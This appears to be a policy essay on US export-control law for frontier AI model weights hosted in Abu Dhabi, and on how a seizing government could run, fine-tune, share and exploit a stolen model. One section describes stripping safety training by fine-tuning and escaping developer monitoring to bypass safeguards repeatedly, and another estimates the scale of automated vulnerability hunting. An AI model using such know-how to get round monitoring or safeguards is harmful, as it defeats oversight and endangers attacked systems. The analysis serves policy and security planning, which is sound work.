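The letter gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules for licensing exports, lets Commerce require a license for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will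 get it.

Commerce gives such an instruction in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. According to Just Security, it has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the Anthropic letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

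HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order applied to transfers between foreign countries and within a single foreign country, as well as to exports from the United States. If Anthropic had kept a copy in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed a license to give that copy to an Emirati agency.

The regulation on military intelligence names countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but not the UAE. Commerce still applied the requirement worldwide because of the risk of diversion. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The trigger was apparently a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government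 directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

On 26 June, Commerce relaxed the order to let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining requirements a few days later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

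The order is legally doubtful, mainly because someone who types a question to a model never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Four House members, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

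These doubts matter less for weights stored abroad. Rozenshtein considers weights "the cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving a foreign national access to them probably counts as a release under that law. So the US government could very likely order a company not to hand its weights to the host government.

The United States could not order the host government to return the weights. A license requirement works through the threat of punishment, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties. American courts can reach Anthropic's executives and bank accounts. Washington could also freeze Emirati investments, but it could not force a ministry in Abu Dhabi to delete the weights, and no inspector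 could confirm that the ministry had deleted every copy.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, says that developers cannot recall them after release. The same is true of a copy stolen by the host government, although only that government has it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For a stolen model, the obvious chokepoint is the supply of chips.

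### The law on weights trained abroad

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most powerful closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) to the list of controlled items under entry 4E091. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

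The text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) applied US export law to frontier model weights produced at a foreign facility if the facility or a major component of it, such as its advanced AI chips, was itself a controlled item. A note extended this to models that someone had further trained or modified. A frontier model trained on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would therefore have come under US export law wherever it went, and so would a stolen copy that the host had fine-tuned.

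It also let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries store controlled weights abroad without an individual license, if the facility met three paragraphs of the department's data center security guidelines and was not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The UAE is not under such an embargo. These conditions are close to what is missing from the published terms for the Abu Dhabi campus, but no one ever had to meet them.

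In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, explained in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce formally rescinded it. Many commentators had taken the announcement as the end of the rule, but a control on model weights was still in effect when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. His letter relied on other powers.

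The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the old rule on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the old rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the November rule removes entry 4E091. The provision on weights made abroad applied only to items in that entry, so it no longer covers anything.

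Commerce can still send a letter, but the section on military intelligence covers only items subject to the EAR. Weights that leave the United States should qualify. For weights trained from scratch in Abu Dhabi, Commerce would need another legal basis, such as the American technology used to make them. That argument is plausible for an American company's model but appears untested.

Finishing a model in the United States therefore has a legal advantage as well as a technical one. Sending the finished weights abroad would be an export, while the legal status of the base model left in the host country is less clear.

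### Why the company would probably side with Washington

A host government with a copy of the weights might hope the developer would keep supporting the model. The developer might even want to, if its largest data center were in that country and its relations with Washington were bad.

In Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (February 2026), Anders Woodruff argues that Washington could stop a company from changing sides like this. A frontier developer that wanted to escape the US government's control would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. The president can use export law to stop the chips from leaving. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving foreigners, after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Neither step needs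 a vote in Congress.

Woodruff also thinks the company could not leave secretly. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need millions. If the company abandoned its American assets instead, it would lose its bank accounts, its American investors and probably its lead. Any large international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to refuse the company as a customer.

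One commenter pointed out that the US government already lets companies build data centers in the Middle East and that the president was going out of his way to allow chip sales to China. Woodruff accepted this as weak evidence that the administration might be permissive, but replied that chip exports keep profits and jobs in the United States, and that a later government could restrict them much more easily than it could bring back a company that had left.

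Another reader doubted Woodruff's claim that moving weights would be illegal. Both were partly right, because in February the Diffusion Rule's control on weights was still in force on paper, but Commerce had promised not to enforce it. The June letter showed how quickly Commerce could fill that gap. Woodruff's other legal tool, IEEPA, may not cover weights, because it does not allow controls on "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review says an AI model arguably falls under that exception.

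A third objection was that over two years or more, the location of existing chips matters less than where companies make and install new ones, and Nvidia has its chips made largely outside the United States. But US export law covers advanced chips made anywhere with certain American technology, so a company that broke with Washington could not simply order new ones from Taiwan. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept the worldwide scope of that provision.

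Woodruff's conclusion seems right for companies. It also means that a host holding a stolen copy should expect no help from the developer, because helping would risk everything the developer has in the United States. But most of these pressures are much weaker against a state. The UAE doesn't need American investors to pay its engineers, and it already has the building and the power station.

In the same discussion, one reader imagined a company that moved to Canada and then built AI close to human level, which would make Canada more independent of the United States. Another replied that a country already has any powerful system inside its borders, because it can send soldiers to take the servers. The reply was about the United States and its own companies, but it applies equally to a model trained in Abu Dhabi.

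### What a copy needs to stay useful

A host that can read the weights can start using the model almost immediately. To keep it useful, the host needs chips, people who can run it, and improvements.

After an open seizure, Washington would presumably stop new chip shipments. Commerce could withdraw the July 2026 rule that lets Emirati agencies buy advanced chips without a license. The November rule lists measures for countries that tolerate evasion of its restrictions, including limits on imports from them and new license requirements for chips. A seizure would surely provoke a response at least as strong.

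A chip embargo would affect the host only slowly. FFTrainer's figures imply about 19 breakdowns a day in a large cluster, or roughly 7,000 a year. Even if every breakdown destroyed a GPU, which is far too pessimistic, a site with 70,000 GPUs would lose about a tenth of them in the first year. A breakdown also does less harm when the host is running a model rather than training one, because it stops only the copy on that server.

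An off switch in the chips would change this calculation, although a host that controlled the site's cables could probably block the shutdown command.

Operating the model would be harder than powering it. The host would need engineers who could run a very large model across thousands of servers, and many of the people who knew the system best would leave or refuse to help. The 2018 act also authorizes the president to regulate certain high-risk activities of Americans, and such rules could make it illegal for Americans to work there. But good software for serving models is free to download, and Emirati companies already run data centers, so a few months of poor performance seems more likely than failure.

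After a seizure, the developer's greatest advantage is that it would keep releasing better models while the host had only the version it seized. The host could train that version further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, but it would be competing against the company that made the original.

| What the host needs | After covert copying | After open seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Its own, kept away from the site | The seized cluster |
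| Replacement chips | Still on sale | Washington can cut them off |
| Skilled staff | A small team that can keep a secret | Whoever stays |
| Newer versions | Can copy each new checkpoint | None from the owner |
| American response | None until someone discovers the theft | Immediate |

A host that secretly copies the weights avoids most of the penalties in the last column, so the argument that a stolen copy soon goes out of date applies mainly to a seizure or a discovered theft.

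### What a seized campus could run

The great advantage of a seizure for the host is the number of chips. The US license for G42 allows up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, enough for a data center of about 100 megawatts. At the same power per chip, the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, which the companies are still preparing for use, would run about 70,000 Blackwell chips. Lennart Heim's estimate for the full campus assumes less power per chip, which would imply 100,000 chips for the first 200 megawatts.

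Suppose the host seizes 70,000 chips and can read the weights of a model with a trillion parameters. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take up 1 terabyte. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them can hold the weights and have about 464 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on.

70,000 chips ÷ 8 chips per copy = 8,750 copies

The number of copies depends heavily on the size of the model. A model with five trillion parameters would need about five times as many chips per copy, which would leave 1,750 copies. The GB300 chips planned for the site have more memory than the B200, so each copy would need fewer of them. Storing the weights at 4 bits would roughly double the number of copies, though the model might make more mistakes.

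Each copy can work on many tasks at once. To produce the next token, the GPUs read at most the full set of weights from memory, and one read serves every task in progress. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second, so eight of them can read 1 terabyte of weights in about 16 milliseconds. If the software reached half that speed and each copy handled 100 tasks, every task would advance by about 32 tokens per second, and the whole site would work on 875,000 tasks at once.

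A running task is not equivalent to a skilled person, and many tasks would fail or repeat one another's work. Still, RAND's strongest class of attacker has 1,000 people for an operation. A government that seized the campus could search for flaws in foreign software on a larger scale than any intelligence service could with human staff.

The seized chips could also train models. At the speeds estimated for a cluster half the size, 70,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half weeks. The host could therefore use the last checkpoint from an interrupted run and, if it had the data and engineers, continue the run.

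A covert copier would have to operate on a smaller scale. With 1,000 chips of its own, it could run 125 copies, or 12,500 tasks, using around 3 megawatts. That would be easy to hide in an ordinary data center and would still be plenty for an intelligence agency. If Emirati agencies bought 35,000 chips under the July rule, they could run 4,375 copies without sending soldiers into the campus.

### Safeguards the copy would lose

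The host could remove the copy's safety training by fine-tuning it, a method that *Beyond the Binary* says also works on open-weight models.

Other safeguards, such as monitoring, are not in the weights. In its June statement, Anthropic said it suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. It therefore aimed to make successful bypasses narrow or expensive, and to detect and stop them quickly through monitoring, which it supported by keeping customer data for 30 days. A government that runs the model on its own machines escapes that monitoring and can try to bypass the safeguards as many times as it likes.

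In June, Commerce judged a possible bypass of Fable 5 serious enough to justify a worldwide license requirement, even though Anthropic could still monitor the model's use and block users. By that standard, a foreign copy with no monitoring would be much more dangerous.

The host could also give a copy of the weights to another state. It would lose almost nothing, since it would keep its own copy, and it might get weapons, money or political support in return. A recipient with more engineers and chips might benefit more from the weights than the host. Gulf governments rely on American protection, which is a strong reason not to do this openly, but a secret transfer might never be discovered.

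US law would be of limited use against such a transfer. Until November 2026, American export controls did not stop foreign data centers from renting computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a license above the equivalent of roughly 330 B200s by their published speed, enough to run about 40 copies of the trillion-parameter model. But the rule limits only computing power, and a courier carrying the weights on a few drives would not need any of the host's chips. A government that had stolen a model would also be unlikely to apply for a license to share it.

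### How quickly a copy ages

The value of a stolen model falls as it becomes cheaper for others to train an equally good one. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means that developers need about a sixth as much computing to reach the same ability a year later. If that pace continues, the cost of matching a model after *t* years is:

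cost after *t* years = original cost ÷ 6^*t*

After six months, *t* is 0.5 and the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.4. The table applies the formula to an imaginary model whose training used $1 billion of computing.

| Time since the theft | Cost falls by a factor of | Cost of matching the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | $640 million |
| 6 months | 2.4 | $410 million |
| 12 months | 6 | $170 million |
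| 18 months | 15 | $68 million |
| 24 months | 36 | $28 million |

The cost halves about every four and a half months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the cost would fall by a factor of 1.7 in six months instead of 2.4. The table doesn't include falling chip prices, which would speed up the decline.

These figures describe what a capable competitor would save by stealing the model. A host without a frontier developer of its own could not train an equal model for $410 million after six months, because it would also need the people and methods that lowered the cost. Stealing the model is therefore worth more to such a host, and for longer.

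If a government can't train a frontier model, a stolen one is better compared with the models it could download for free. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, puts the gap at about 15% in performance, although a difference in test scores can't be converted directly into months. Once an open-weight model matches the stolen one, the host gains little more from the theft. The Diffusion Rule followed similar logic when it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one.

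If open models take six months to match a newly released model, a copy of that model gives the host its abilities about six months early. A copy taken from a training site can give a longer lead, because the developer hasn't released the model yet. If the release is three months away, the host is nine months ahead of the open models. That makes a training site a better target than a site that serves finished models, although an unfinished checkpoint is less capable.

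However, a stolen copy keeps its abilities as it ages, so if it can find a certain kind of software flaw today, it will still be able to find it in two years. By then, defenders with better models may have found and repaired many of those flaws, but hospitals, factories and water systems keep using old software long after a fix comes out. The table therefore understates how long a copy stays useful for attacking poorly maintained systems.

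### A short lead in a crisis

Six months is a short time for a company, but many international crises end sooner. Suppose a dispute between the host and a neighbour lasts two months. The cost of matching the stolen model would fall by only about a quarter in that time. If the neighbour had no comparable model, it would still have to train one or persuade an American company to provide access, and either could take most of the two months.

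The abilities that worried Washington in June are especially useful over such a short period. Mayer Brown describes them as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working code to exploit them. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw in an important system, while defenders have to find many flaws and patch every affected machine. A host that started searching on the first day of a crisis could have results before most of its targets had changed anything.

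US control of the newest weights would still help in such a crisis. Washington could let the neighbour use a better model for defence, and the original developer could study its own copy to predict which flaws the host would find with the stolen one. The developer could start this work immediately after an open seizure, but if the host had copied the weights secretly, the neighbour might first learn of the copy from an attack.

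Faster progress makes a stolen copy obsolete sooner, which increases the value of controlling the next model. But it also makes each month of lead more valuable, because a model three months ahead is then further ahead in ability. A government planning to use the copy within weeks would care mostly about the lead. A government that wanted to build an industry on the copy would soon need newer weights, and after a seizure it could not expect the owner to supply them.
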